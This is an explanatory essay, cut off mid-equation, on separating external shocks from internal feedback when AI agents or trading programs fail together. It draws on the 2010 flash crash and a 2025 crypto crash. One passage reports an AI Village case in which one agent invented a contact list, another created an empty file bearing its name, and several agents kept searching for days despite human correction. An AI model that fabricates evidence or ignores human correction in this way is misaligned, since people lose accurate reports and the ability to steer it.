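# How to tell internal feedback from external shocks when AI agents fail together

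## What counts as an inside or an outside cause

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out with software tools and taking in the result. Companies now run many such agents, and agents from different companies interact in shops, markets and shared files. Sometimes many of them fail suddenly and together. The cause may lie outside the group, in a false report or a broken service, or the agents may have driven one another into the failure. Both may also happen at once. People who study earthquakes, financial crashes and computer outages have worked for decades on telling these causes apart. They usually call causes from outside a system *exogenous* and causes from inside it *endogenous*.

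In a hypothetical case, a supplier sells industrial bearings through a website that shows how many are left. Ten manufacturers buy there, each through its own purchasing agent. At 9:00 a trade news site falsely reports that the supplier's factory has burned down. One manufacturer's agent reads the report and places an extra order, which lowers the number on the website. Another agent hasn't seen the report, but it has instructions to buy early when stock runs low, so it orders too, and the number drops again. By 9:06 ten extra orders have emptied the warehouse. At 9:20 the news site withdraws the story.

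The supplier's sales manager would probably say the false report caused the run. A software engineer would point to the agents, nine of which were reacting to a falling stock count that other agents had pushed down. An auditor might say that a warehouse with so little slack, and a live stock count that every buyer can watch, was going to run out sooner or later. These answers are compatible because "What caused it?" combines three questions: what started the run, what made it large, and what made the system liable to it.

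Engineers split real outages in the same way. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures, which are failures that carry on after the disturbance that began them has gone. They describe 22, at 11 organisations, and for each they look for the trigger and for the "sustaining effect" that kept the failure going. Their general model adds a vulnerable state, in which a system carries a high load successfully as long as nothing disturbs it. The most common sustaining effect, in more than half of the cases, was retrying: programs that got no answer sent their requests again and so added to the overload. About 45% of the incidents had more than one trigger, so even "what started it?" need not have a single answer. (The authors picked these incidents because they showed a sustaining effect, so the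 sample can't tell anyone how common such effects are among outages in general.)

Their example of a vulnerable state starts with a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a store of ready-made answers, which handles 90% of requests, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. This is cheaper than buying more databases and works well until the cache fails. Even before anything goes wrong, the service has a standing vulnerability that the operator accepted for a good reason.

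### Shock, feedback, common cause, contagion

An *external shock*, or trigger, is an event that originates outside the group of agents, is not caused by their earlier actions, and sets off a change in their behaviour. The false report is an external shock provided the agents had no part in it. If a reporter wrote the story after noticing odd orders that the same agents had placed the week before, the report is a later step in a feedback loop, even though it looks like a shock.

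*Internal feedback* is a loop in which agents' actions change what other agents see, and so cause more actions of the same kind. For example, when ten purchasing agents watch the same stock count, their orders lower the count, and the lower count prompts more orders. Together they can empty a warehouse, even if each is sensibly topping up its stock in good time. No agent has to malfunction for this to happen. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to parts that would each settle down after a disturbance if left alone, but whose responses disturb one another when the parts are combined.

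*Amplification* is the part of an outcome that exists only because feedback enlarged a trigger's effect. In this case, nine of the ten orders are amplification.

If all ten agents instead read the false report and order within the same second, before the stock count can move, the warehouse ends up just as empty without any feedback. The ten orders have a *common cause*, meaning a shared input, task, model or supplier that makes agents act alike without influencing one another. In *contagion*, by contrast, a behaviour spreads from one agent to another through something the second agent observed.

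Inside and outside causes are hard to tell apart from the result alone. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a group of agents can settle on the same wrong answer. The agents may share a base model and therefore its mistakes, or they may defer to what looks like the majority view. As evidence of shared mistakes, the framework cites Kim and colleagues, who tested more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that agents influenced one another.

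Contagion leaves different evidence when the records are good enough to show it. Reid and colleagues retell a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. The false information came from an agent's own output, not from an outsider, so a failure of this kind can happen without any external shock.

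### Where the system ends

All of these terms depend on which agents belong to the group. If the group includes only one manufacturer's agent, the other nine manufacturers' orders are external shocks that arrive through the website, but if it includes all ten agents, the same orders are internal feedback. If the news site turns out to use an agent that writes stories from stock data, the group could be widened to include that agent too. The false report would then be internal, and the incident would no longer have an outside cause.

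Farahbakhsh and colleagues formalize this. In their model, a system consists of variables and actions that change them, and an environment outside the system's control can write to some of the variables. When two systems combine, one may take over writing to a variable in the other that the environment used to write to. An input that was external to one system thus becomes internal to the combined system, even though the input itself has not changed.

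The line between inside and outside can also move without anyone deciding to move it. Reid and colleagues warn about companies that believe they govern every agent in their system because their customers or suppliers are human. Once a customer sends an agent to communicate for them, the system includes an agent that the company does not control and can fail in ways that the company never planned for.

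There is probably no correct boundary. A manufacturer that wants to repair its own agent has reason to draw a narrow one, while a regulator has reason to draw a wide one. But the investigator has to choose a boundary before sorting the causes, and has to say where it is. Otherwise each party can draw it so that the cause falls outside. Each of the ten manufacturers can then truthfully report that its agent only reacted to an outside event, even though the agents were reacting to one another in a loop.

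### How one shock becomes ten events

The simplest model of feedback has a single parameter. The *branching ratio*, written n, is the average number of further events that one event directly sets off. One shock is one event. It sets off n more, each of those sets off n in turn, which makes n² in the next generation, and so on. The total is

S = 1 + n + n² + n³ + …

Multiplying both sides by n makes the right-hand side the same sum without its leading 1, so nS = S − 1, which gives S = 1/(1 − n). This holds as long as n is below 1, when cascades die out.

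| Branching ratio n | Events per shock | Events set off by other events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 (50%) |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 (99%) |

*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) applies the same steps to price changes. Dividing the shock's n/(1 − n) descendants by the total of 1/(1 − n) events, which includes the shock, gives n, so the branching ratio is also the share of all events that is internal. If shocks keep arriving at a *baseline rate* μ, the rate at which events would arrive if no event set off another, the total rate is μ/(1 − n).

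Between the last two rows of the table, the reaction each event provokes rises by only a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, but the outcome grows tenfold. When this value is near 1, small changes in how readily agents respond to one another have a large effect on the outcome.

These are averages, and individual cascades vary widely around them. If the number of events each event sets off follows a Poisson distribution, as the standard models assume, then at n = 0.9 about 41% of shocks set off nothing, while a few set off hundreds of events. Cascade size, counting the initial shock, has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so a single run of ten orders is very weak evidence about n.

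The total number of events also can't separate shocks from feedback by itself. A hundred events may be a hundred unrelated shocks with n at zero, ten shocks with n at 0.9, or one shock with n at 0.99. An investigator needs the timing of the events to tell these cases apart. Estimating n from such records is a separate subject.

The share of orders that counts as internal also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Suppose each order triggers 0.9 further orders on average, spread evenly across the ten manufacturers, including the one that placed it. Each order then triggers only 0.09 further orders from the same manufacturer. An analyst who draws the boundary around one manufacturer would correctly classify 9% of its orders as internal, while one who draws it around all ten would correctly classify 90% as internal.

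The internal share also cannot equal n when n is above 1, because a share cannot exceed 100%. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026), a study of the standard model of self-exciting events, points out that n can rise above 1 for a while without the number of events becoming infinite. The average event then sets off more than one other, and activity grows exponentially until something stops it. In simulations with an episode at n = 1.35, a median of 92% of all events were internal. Someone who mistook that share for the branching ratio would wrongly conclude that cascades had been dying out all along. The run on bearings may have been such an episode, one that ended only because the warehouse was empty.

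The model does not fit systems whose response is out of proportion to the shock. Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulate a server that can process 35 requests per time step. Clients normally send 30 per step and resend a request if they get no answer after four steps. A modest surge causes a brief delay before the queue clears. If the surge exceeds a certain threshold, the repeated requests alone keep the server overloaded, and the backlog keeps growing after the surge ends. "Events per shock" then has no fixed value, because it depends on whether the shock crossed the threshold.

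### Four worlds and a surplus

At n = 0.9, nine in ten orders are internal, but none of the ten would occur without the false report. Because both statements are true, people can keep disagreeing about whether the cause is internal or external if each side considers only one of them.

It helps to write down all the combinations. If the website did not show the stock count, the agents could not react to one another's orders, which would remove the feedback.

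| Extra orders | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No false report | 0 | 0 |
| False report | 1 | 10 |

Only the bottom right cell describes what happened, and the other three are claims about what would have happened. Investigators have to fill those in by argument or with a *counterfactual run*, a replay or simulation that removes one suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. Researchers have done this with simulated markets of AI traders.

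With both the report and the feedback present, there are ten orders. Removing the report eliminates all ten, and removing only the feedback eliminates nine. These numbers can't be the two causes' separate contributions, because they add up to nineteen. In a world with neither cause, adding only the report produces one order and adding only the feedback produces none, which leaves nine of the ten unexplained. Those nine occur only when the report and the feedback are both present, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

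The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, can still divide the surplus. It adds the causes one at a time and averages how much each one adds over all possible sequences. If the report comes first, it adds 1 order and the feedback then adds 9. If the feedback comes first, it adds 0 and the report then adds 10. The averages are 5.5 for the report and 4.5 for the feedback. The rule therefore credits the report with the one order it produces alone and splits the other nine equally between the two causes.

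Halving the surplus is a convention, so the result isn't a measurement. Because of the halving, the two shares approach half each as feedback gets stronger, and at n = 0.99 the split is 50.5 to 49.5. The split also depends on how finely the investigator lists the causes. An investigator could count the feedback as two ingredients, the visible stock count and the agents' rule for reacting to it, since the loop needs both. The surplus would then fall into three equal parts, and the report's share would drop from 5.5 to 4, even though nothing in the warehouse had changed. A court or an insurer may well need some rule for dividing a loss, and this is a reasonable one, but it doesn't uncover a fact about the incident.

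Reid and colleagues, writing about governance, reach a similar conclusion. They list three ways an attempt to identify the responsible agent can fail. The first is that the records are incomplete, and the second is that the records are complete but the decisive step is hard to pick out. Better record-keeping helps with both. The third is what they call diffuse causation, where many individually reasonable actions combine to cause the harm and there is no decisive step. The harm can then be attributed only to the agents as a group. Reid and colleagues are concerned with attribution among agents, but the same logic applies between a group of agents and its trigger, so even a more detailed log would not show which of the two causes was responsible for the nine.

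Some researchers do treat the inside cause as the main one. Bronson and colleagues, who introduced the idea of metastable failures, regard the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause (quoted in Brooker 2021). Many different triggers lead to the same failure, so repairing the loop prevents more future outages. Sornette (2026) goes further in *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, arguing that when stress has built up inside a system for a long time, the small outside push that finally tips it deserves little of the blame. He compares the push to a last drop, because the system's own organisation had already brought it to the brink.

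Both arguments depend on an assumption about how long the zero in the top right cell of the table would last. If false reports of this sort appear every week, deleting one delays the run by only a few days, and the last-drop view is about right. If such a report appears once in twenty years, deleting it would have saved the stock, and it seems odd to call it incidental. We can count how often triggers arrive to see which case applies.

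When people call a crisis internal, they are largely making a claim about what made the system vulnerable, and much less about what started the event. They seldom mean that nothing came from outside. Sornette observes in *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* that most natural and social systems receive outside disturbances all the time, so a large event may be the system's response to a steady flow of small ones. In *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021) build on the idea that internal shocks appear only in systems that are already fragile, close to an instability.

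### Who would have to act

Blocking triggers is a job for the news site, which can check its stories, and for the manufacturers, which can require a second source before an agent acts on a report. Halving the number of false reports halves the extra orders over a year, but each run that still happens is as large as before.

Weakening the feedback is mostly the supplier's job. It can hide the live count, limit extra orders per customer or hold each order for an hour. In the simple model, lowering n from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the total from ten events per shock to five, the same reduction as halving the number of triggers. For marketplaces that many companies share, Reid and colleagues assign transaction delays and automatic halts to the operator, because no single participant sees the whole pattern. Delays slow everyone's orders, including honest ones.

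In the version where all ten agents read the report and ordered at once, the extra orders had a common cause, so hiding the count or slowing the reaction to it would not have helped. The fix is to make the agents less alike by giving them different models, instructions or sources of news. A company can do this for its own agents, but Reid and colleagues note that nobody who deploys an agent on the open internet can observe how many of the others run on the same model. Variety is also a weak defence against contagion. The invented contact list spread among the agents in the AI Village even though they came from several companies.

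## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the price of a single American stock-index contract fell about 5% in 13 minutes and recovered in the next 23. More than 15,000 accounts traded the contract that day. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost roughly 1,000 points during the fall. No economic news explains such a rapid fall and recovery. Many of the traders were automatic programs, much simpler than today's AI agents but able to react to one another within milliseconds. Researchers have unusually good records of the trading but still disagree about what caused the crash.

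### From 2:32 to 3:08

The crash began in E-mini futures, contracts whose holders gain or lose money depending on how the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, moves. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that afternoon. E-minis trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, whose computers keep an *order book*, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Anyone who wants to trade at once has to accept a waiting offer. If there are many offers close to the current price, the market is *liquid*, and a large sale moves the price only a little.

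On 30 September 2010, the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reprints that report's account of the afternoon and adds detail from the exchange's trading records. All times are New York time.

By early afternoon, bad news from Europe had worried investors, prices were already swinging unusually widely, and fewer orders were waiting to be filled.

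At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. The press later named the company as Waddell & Reed. It used an automated program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

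Some of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much. Others were investors who wanted to own the contract. The rest were *arbitrageurs*, who buy something where it is cheap and sell nearly the same thing where it is expensive. They bought E-minis and sold either SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, or the underlying shares. This spread the selling pressure from the Chicago futures market to the stock market.

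The high-frequency traders bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes, close to the most they usually hold. Some of them then began to sell aggressively, and when prices were near their lowest, many of their sales went to other high-frequency traders, who sold in turn. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, while their combined holding changed by only 200. Kirilenko and colleagues call this the "hot potato" effect.

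All this passing around counted as volume, so each time two high-frequency traders exchanged a contract, the next quota for the fund's program went up. The decision to sell was therefore an external shock, but the pace of the selling was partly internal feedback. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this loop was. It could have kept itself going only if each contract the program sold led to about ten more being traded within a minute, because the quota was 9% of volume and 9% of eleven contracts is about one.

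By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The buy orders left in the E-mini book covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain how it works in the later journal version of *The Flash Crash*. Many traders leave *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. If such a cascade would move the E-mini more than six index points, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

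Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The E-mini steadied and began to climb, and SPY followed. Many single shares kept falling, because small investors' stop orders were now reaching markets with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives two examples. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, while Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Such prices came from *stub quotes*, placeholder offers that dealers had left in the book at prices they never expected to trade at. Once the real offers were gone, the computers matched incoming orders with the placeholders. By 3:08 the E-mini and most shares were close to where they had started.

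### The sell program and the exchange's objection

The regulators' staffs treated the sell program as the trigger. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected the day after they published. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and that the fund sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

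CME Group's figures agree with the regulators', although it had reasons to defend both its market and a customer that had broken no rule. If the program had sold 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time prices hit bottom, it sold the other 40,000, or 53%, afterwards.

The 5% doesn't clear the program, though. At a branching ratio of 0.95, the trigger itself would account for only 5% of what happened. A seller who had nothing to do with the crash might also have made 5% of the sales. Both stories predict a small share, and the figure can't decide between them. (Other researchers have estimated the branching ratio around the crash from the timing of trades.)

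The sales during the recovery are much better evidence. The same program, following the same rule, sold more contracts after the pause than before it, yet the price rose. Kirilenko and colleagues found the same pattern among sellers generally. Accounts that ended the day having sold far more than they bought made net sales of 83,599 contracts while the price was falling and 110,177 while it was rising. Heavy selling was therefore not enough to bring the price down, which also depended on how many buyers were present and what they would pay.

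One way to estimate the program's own effect is to calculate how far a sale of that size would normally move the price. Kyle and Obizhaeva did this in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2016), using a formula that needs only the size of the sale, the usual trading volume and the usual size of price swings. They took its parameters from more than 400,000 trades in individual stocks and applied it to five crashes.

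| Crash | Sales as share of average daily volume | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 265% | 46% | 25% |
| October 1987 | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| George Soros's sales, October 1987 | 2.3% | 6.3% | 22% |
| Société Générale's sales, January 2008 | 28% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| 6 May 2010 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

By this estimate, the sell program alone explains about an eighth of the fall. The other seven-eighths may not all be amplification, because the formula doesn't include the speed of the sale. The two crashes with the largest unexplained part, Soros's and the one in 2010, are the two in which the seller finished within minutes, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suspect that speed is the reason. A hurried sale can move a price further even if no trader reacts to any other, because buyers need time to arrive. The eighth is also a rough guide at best, since the formula missed by nearly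 a factor of two in both 1929 and October 1987, in opposite directions.

### Sixteen accounts that behaved as usual

In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers named reliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues could check this because some of them had worked at the CFTC and had the exchange's audit trail. For every E-mini trade, it records the buying and selling accounts, the time to the second, the sequence within that second, and which side accepted the other's waiting offer. They identified 16 high-frequency traders and 179 slower *market makers*, who also make money as intermediaries between buyers and sellers. They classified accounts using only trades from 3–5 May, so an account's behaviour during the crash could not affect its group.

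The records also make it possible to see who took the other side of the selling between 2:32 and 2:45:28.

| Group | Net change in contracts held |
|---|---|
| Fundamental sellers (ended the day well down) | −83,599 |
| Fundamental buyers (ended the day well up) | +49,665 |
| Opportunistic traders (arbitrageurs and others) | +31,446 |
| High-frequency traders, market makers and small traders | +2,488 |

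Fundamental sellers sold a gross total of 94,101 contracts in this phase. The fund sold 35,000 of these, a little over a third. The other 59,000 were about seven times what the whole group sold in the same minutes of an average day on 3–5 May. Those sales had a common cause if the sellers were all responding to the news from Europe, but they were internal feedback if the sellers were reacting to the falling price. An audit trail can't distinguish the two because it records who sold and in which second, but not why.

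Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the high-frequency traders had changed their behaviour by relating the change in the traders' holdings each second to the change in price over that second and the previous twenty. On 3–5 May, these traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible step, than in a second when it didn't move. If they had started the crash by dumping contracts or by withdrawing, this relationship should have shifted during the fall. All but one of the estimated shifts were statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the market makers' pattern did change.

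Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Traders can worsen a crash through a feedback loop without changing their behaviour. When only 100 contracts are left at the best price, a fast trader can take them all and immediately offer to trade at the next price. High-frequency traders accounted for 34% of aggressive buying (buying that accepts a waiting offer) on 3–5 May, but 58% of the last 100 contracts before a price rise. On a calm day this makes a price change happen a few milliseconds sooner. On 6 May the price dropped through a level in this way 4,377 times, more than on the three previous days together. Slower market makers lose a little each time, and Kirilenko and colleagues argue that they respond by holding less, which leaves the market less able to absorb the next large sale.

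The researchers argued for that last step but did not measure it. The CFTC closed academic access to the data before they could estimate how much fast trading cost the market makers. One of their own figures also complicates the story, because the high-frequency traders' share of those last 100 contracts dropped to about 39% on 6 May as other fast traders took over part of the business.

The high-frequency traders and market makers had little capacity to absorb the selling in any case. In the journal version, their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while the sell program totaled 75,000. They could pass contracts on quickly, but other traders had to hold them.

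So looking for changed behaviour is a good way to test whether a group started a crash, but it doesn't reliably show whether the group made the crash worse. To find that out, an investigator would need to know how the afternoon would have gone if slower traders had replaced those 16. Outsiders can't repeat the search for changed behaviour because the account records are confidential. For US shares, no comparable record existed until regulators ordered one after the crash.

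### A broken link between markets

Arbitrageurs normally connect sellers in Chicago with buyers in New York by buying E-minis from the sellers and selling SPY to the buyers. If the arbitrageurs stop, only the buyers in Chicago are left, and the price has to drop further to attract enough of them. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that this happened on 6 May.

They looked for price gaps. An identical share should cost almost the same on every exchange, since otherwise someone can profit from the difference. Menkveld's *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (2017) gives the example of the manufacturer 3M, whose share price on BATS, one of about a dozen US stock exchanges, drifted away from its price elsewhere just before the plunge. Seconds before the plunge, unusually wide gaps also opened between the E-mini and SPY and in the 31 hardest-hit shares of the index. Yueshen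 adds, in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, that the shares whose gaps opened first also crashed first.

Menkveld and Yueshen also had the fund's own trading data. At the worst moment, the fund was selling E-minis for more than 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. They estimate that the break cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, which makes it one of the main victims of the crash it had been blamed for.

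Menkveld and Yueshen, quoted by Aldrich and colleagues, estimate that the link broke at roughly 2:44:27. The E-mini had been dropping steeply since about 2:42, so the break came too late to have started the fall, though it may explain why the last minute was so violent.

What broke the link is less clear. Yueshen mentions that even a cable fault can disconnect markets. Aldrich and colleagues tested the connection directly, using every order in the E-mini book and every displayed order for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange in New Jersey. SPY orders on Nasdaq normally shift seven or eight milliseconds after the E-mini price changes in Chicago. That response continued until the pause, a full minute after the prices had diverged, so the signals were still arriving and traders were still acting on them. It disappeared only after the pause and returned at about 2:55.

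Aldrich and colleagues suspect that the arbitrageurs reached the limits their clearing firms had set. With the price moving in one direction, they had to keep buying E-minis and selling SPY, with no chance to unwind. If so, the falling price broke the link between the two markets, which then deepened the fall, and the episode counts as internal feedback. If a cable fault had broken the link instead, it would have been a second external shock. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their own evidence as suggestive.

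The five-second pause comes close to a natural experiment for separating feedback from external shocks. It interrupted trading among the programs without changing the news or the fund's plans, and the E-mini stopped falling, as one would expect if feedback was driving the last part of the drop. However, the safeguard only operates when the price is already plunging, so a pause will often come near a low point whether or not it helps.

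The public price feed also changed at nearly the same time. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades had been reaching the feed later and later since about the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Perhaps traders had withdrawn because they no longer trusted the prices on their screens, and came back when the labels cleared up the confusion. Or perhaps the frantic trading caused the delays and nobody acted on them. Aldrich and colleagues call the first explanation preliminary and say that settling the question would take private information about which feeds the trading programs used.

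### The charges against Navinder Sarao

On 21 April 2015, police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis there on his own account. US authorities accused him of *spoofing*, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. A large block of sell orders can make other traders believe that the price is about to drop, so they sell and make it drop. *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* (Peterson, 2015) puts his alleged profit at $40 million. The CFTC alleged in its complaint, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, that his activity directly contributed to the crash. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but we can't infer from his plea how the market would have behaved without him.

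Kirilenko and colleagues' audit trail is of little use here, because it covers only completed trades and spoofers don't intend their orders to become trades. Aldrich and colleagues had all the waiting E-mini orders at ten price levels on each side. According to the criminal complaint, Sarao's program most often placed orders for 600 contracts at each of the fourth to seventh levels, 2,400 in all. The order book fits this account, since in the half hour before the crash sell orders far outnumbered buy orders at the deeper levels, while the two were roughly in balance at the levels nearest the current price.

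They then measured how such an imbalance affects prices, using 34 trading days between April 2010 and August 2011. An extra 2,400 contracts on the sell side at those levels was associated with a price change of at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds (a basis point is a hundredth of 1%). Even if Sarao had added another 2,400 contracts every five seconds for two hours, the effects would add up to less than 20 basis points, whereas the market fell by about 500.

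The government's expert, the economist Terrence Hendershott, had found a significant effect. Aldrich and colleagues, in the test most like his, got an effect of similar size but couldn't distinguish it from zero. For the levels where Sarao placed his orders, the effect was significant only when the sample included 6 May itself. This is a weakness in the case against him, because if a trader runs a harmless program on a day when prices collapse for some other reason, a statistical test that includes that day can make the program look harmful.

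The defence still has a gap, because an average over 34 days mostly describes an orderly market, and a market close to a threshold may respond quite differently to the same orders, like the server that handles a modest surge but locks up after a slightly larger one. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can now disprove that other programs were monitoring the deep levels and withdrew because of what they detected there. They think it unlikely that the crash depended on Sarao, but add that the market was so fragile that any of millions of actions, including his, might have triggered the crash, and that he could not have foreseen it.

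### The same suspects on harmless days

If a proposed trigger was present on other days and no crash followed, it can't have been sufficient by itself. Each trigger proposed for the flash crash was present on such days.

| Suspect | Comparable occasion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A very large sell program | Two at least as large in the previous 12 months | No crash |
| The fund's own program | The minutes after the pause | Prices rose |
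| Sell orders piled up deep in the book | Several days in late April and early May 2010 | No crash |
| A nervous and very busy market | 9 August 2011 | No crash |

The first row comes from the joint report, and its details matter more than the count. One of the two earlier programs belonged to the same fund. That time, the fund combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold 75,000 in about twenty minutes. The comparison is evidence against size as the explanation, but speed and the state of the market remain possible explanations. It also depends on which trades count as similar. Nautilus says that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of such trades a year without trouble, which can't be true of sales this large.

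Aldrich and colleagues chose 9 August 2011 for comparison with 6 May 2010 because the exchange handled more messages that day than ever before, and because political worries affected the market on both days. Between 2:15 and 3:15 the E-mini followed a similar path on both afternoons, apart from the plunge and rebound. By August 2011, however, regulators had banned stub quotes and introduced trading pauses for single shares, so the presence of a trigger was not the only difference between the two markets.

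Harmless precedents are also weaker evidence than they seem, because even under strong feedback many shocks set off nothing by chance. Suppose that a fast sale of 75,000 contracts had an even chance of crashing the market. Two such sales in a row would still be harmless one time in four. An investigator with only two precedents can therefore say little more than that the trigger doesn't always cause a crash. Showing that the crash would have happened that day without the sale requires a counterfactual, which precedents alone can't provide.

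A warning sign of fragility would help, because one could then compare only days on which the market was equally vulnerable. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) proposed one, called VPIN, in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*. It is meant to measure how risky it has become to trade with whoever is currently buying or selling, and they found that it rose in the hours and days before the crash. But *VPIN and the Flash Crash* reports that VPIN reached its record only after the crash, and that any predictive power it has comes mainly from a mechanical link with the amount of trading. If VPIN rises mainly because trading is heavy, it is of little use for finding out why the heavy trading began.

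### Where the explanations conflict

Most of these explanations answer different questions. The sell program or Sarao's orders may have started the fall. The hot potato trading and the broken link between markets could each explain why it became so large, and each is compatible with either trigger. The thin order book and the stub quotes made the market liable to crash, whoever sold first.

CME Group and the regulators disagree less than they appear to. CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash and said that regulators had reached the same conclusion, although the regulators' joint report begins the sequence with a sale of futures. Both accounts can be right only because "cause" can mean either what started the crash or what contributed most to it.

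Two conflicts are about facts. Hendershott disagrees with Aldrich and colleagues about whether orders deep in the book move the price appreciably. It is also unclear why the market turned around at 2:45, because the pause and the labels on late trades came too close together for anyone to separate their effects. Aldrich and colleagues note that both may have been necessary.

### October 2025, when everyone saw the trigger

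Cryptocurrency markets crashed on 10–11 October 2025, and this time the external shock was public. President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on imports from China on 10 October. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to below $105,000 within the day, and many smaller coins fell by a much larger percentage for a few minutes.

Here the feedback was built into the exchanges' rules. A trader can put down $10 as collateral and hold $100 worth of bitcoin. When the price has fallen by nearly 10%, the collateral is almost gone, and the exchange automatically sells the position, which traders call a *liquidation*. The forced sale lowers the price, which can use up the next trader's collateral. CoinGlass, which collects data from the exchanges, counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, across about 1.6 million accounts. It said the true total was probably higher, because Binance,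 the largest exchange, publishes at most one liquidation per second.

The $19 billion in liquidations includes some that the tariff news would have caused even if forced sales had no effect on prices, so it doesn't measure amplification alone. Separating the two effects would require knowing how prices would have moved without the liquidations. A milder precedent gives a hint. When Trump ordered tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China at the start of February 2025, CoinGlass counted a little over $2 billion in one day's liquidations. That was about a ninth as much after a similar kind of shock, though the tariffs were different and traders had probably borrowed a different amount.

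The sharpest dispute was over a fault at Binance. USDe, a token designed to be worth $1, dropped to about $0.65 there while staying much closer to $1 elsewhere. Binance valued its customers' collateral at the prices on its own market, so people who had put up USDe lost positions solely because of its price there. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. Some traders blamed the fault for the whole crash. Binance responded that the wider market reached its low between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC, and that USDe and two other tokens departed from their normal values only after 21:36.

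If those times are right, USDe failed too late to have caused the low, just as a link that broke at 2:44 can't have started a fall that was under way at 2:42. But the times come from the company with the most to lose, and they cover only the three tokens. Customers also complained that they couldn't trade or add collateral while prices were falling, and the timeline doesn't show how much that added to the fall.

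## Measuring how much trading is set off by earlier trading

An audit trail shows who sold on 6 May 2010 and in which second, but not which sales were reactions to earlier ones. Several groups of researchers have tried to estimate the share of such reactions from the times of events alone. They fit a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, and estimate the share from the model's branching ratio, n. Two groups applied the model to E-mini futures. One found that n had risen from about 0.3 in 1998 to between 0.7 and 0.8 in 2010, while the other found that it had been close to 1 all along. Their dispute revealed an error that can make unrelated events look like a chain reaction, and the same error can affect an analysis of AI agents' actions.

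### A rate that jumps after every event

Alan Hawkes, a statistician, published the model in 1971, and seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. A *Hawkes process* describes the event rate λ(t), the number of events to expect per unit of time at moment t, given everything that has happened so far:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the baseline rate. The sum runs over all past events, which happened at times tᵢ. The function φ, the *memory kernel*, gives the extra rate that an event still contributes after a time t − tᵢ has passed. In the simplest version the extra rate is highest immediately after the event and then decays exponentially, with a memory time τ:

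φ(u) = (n/τ) e^(−u/τ)

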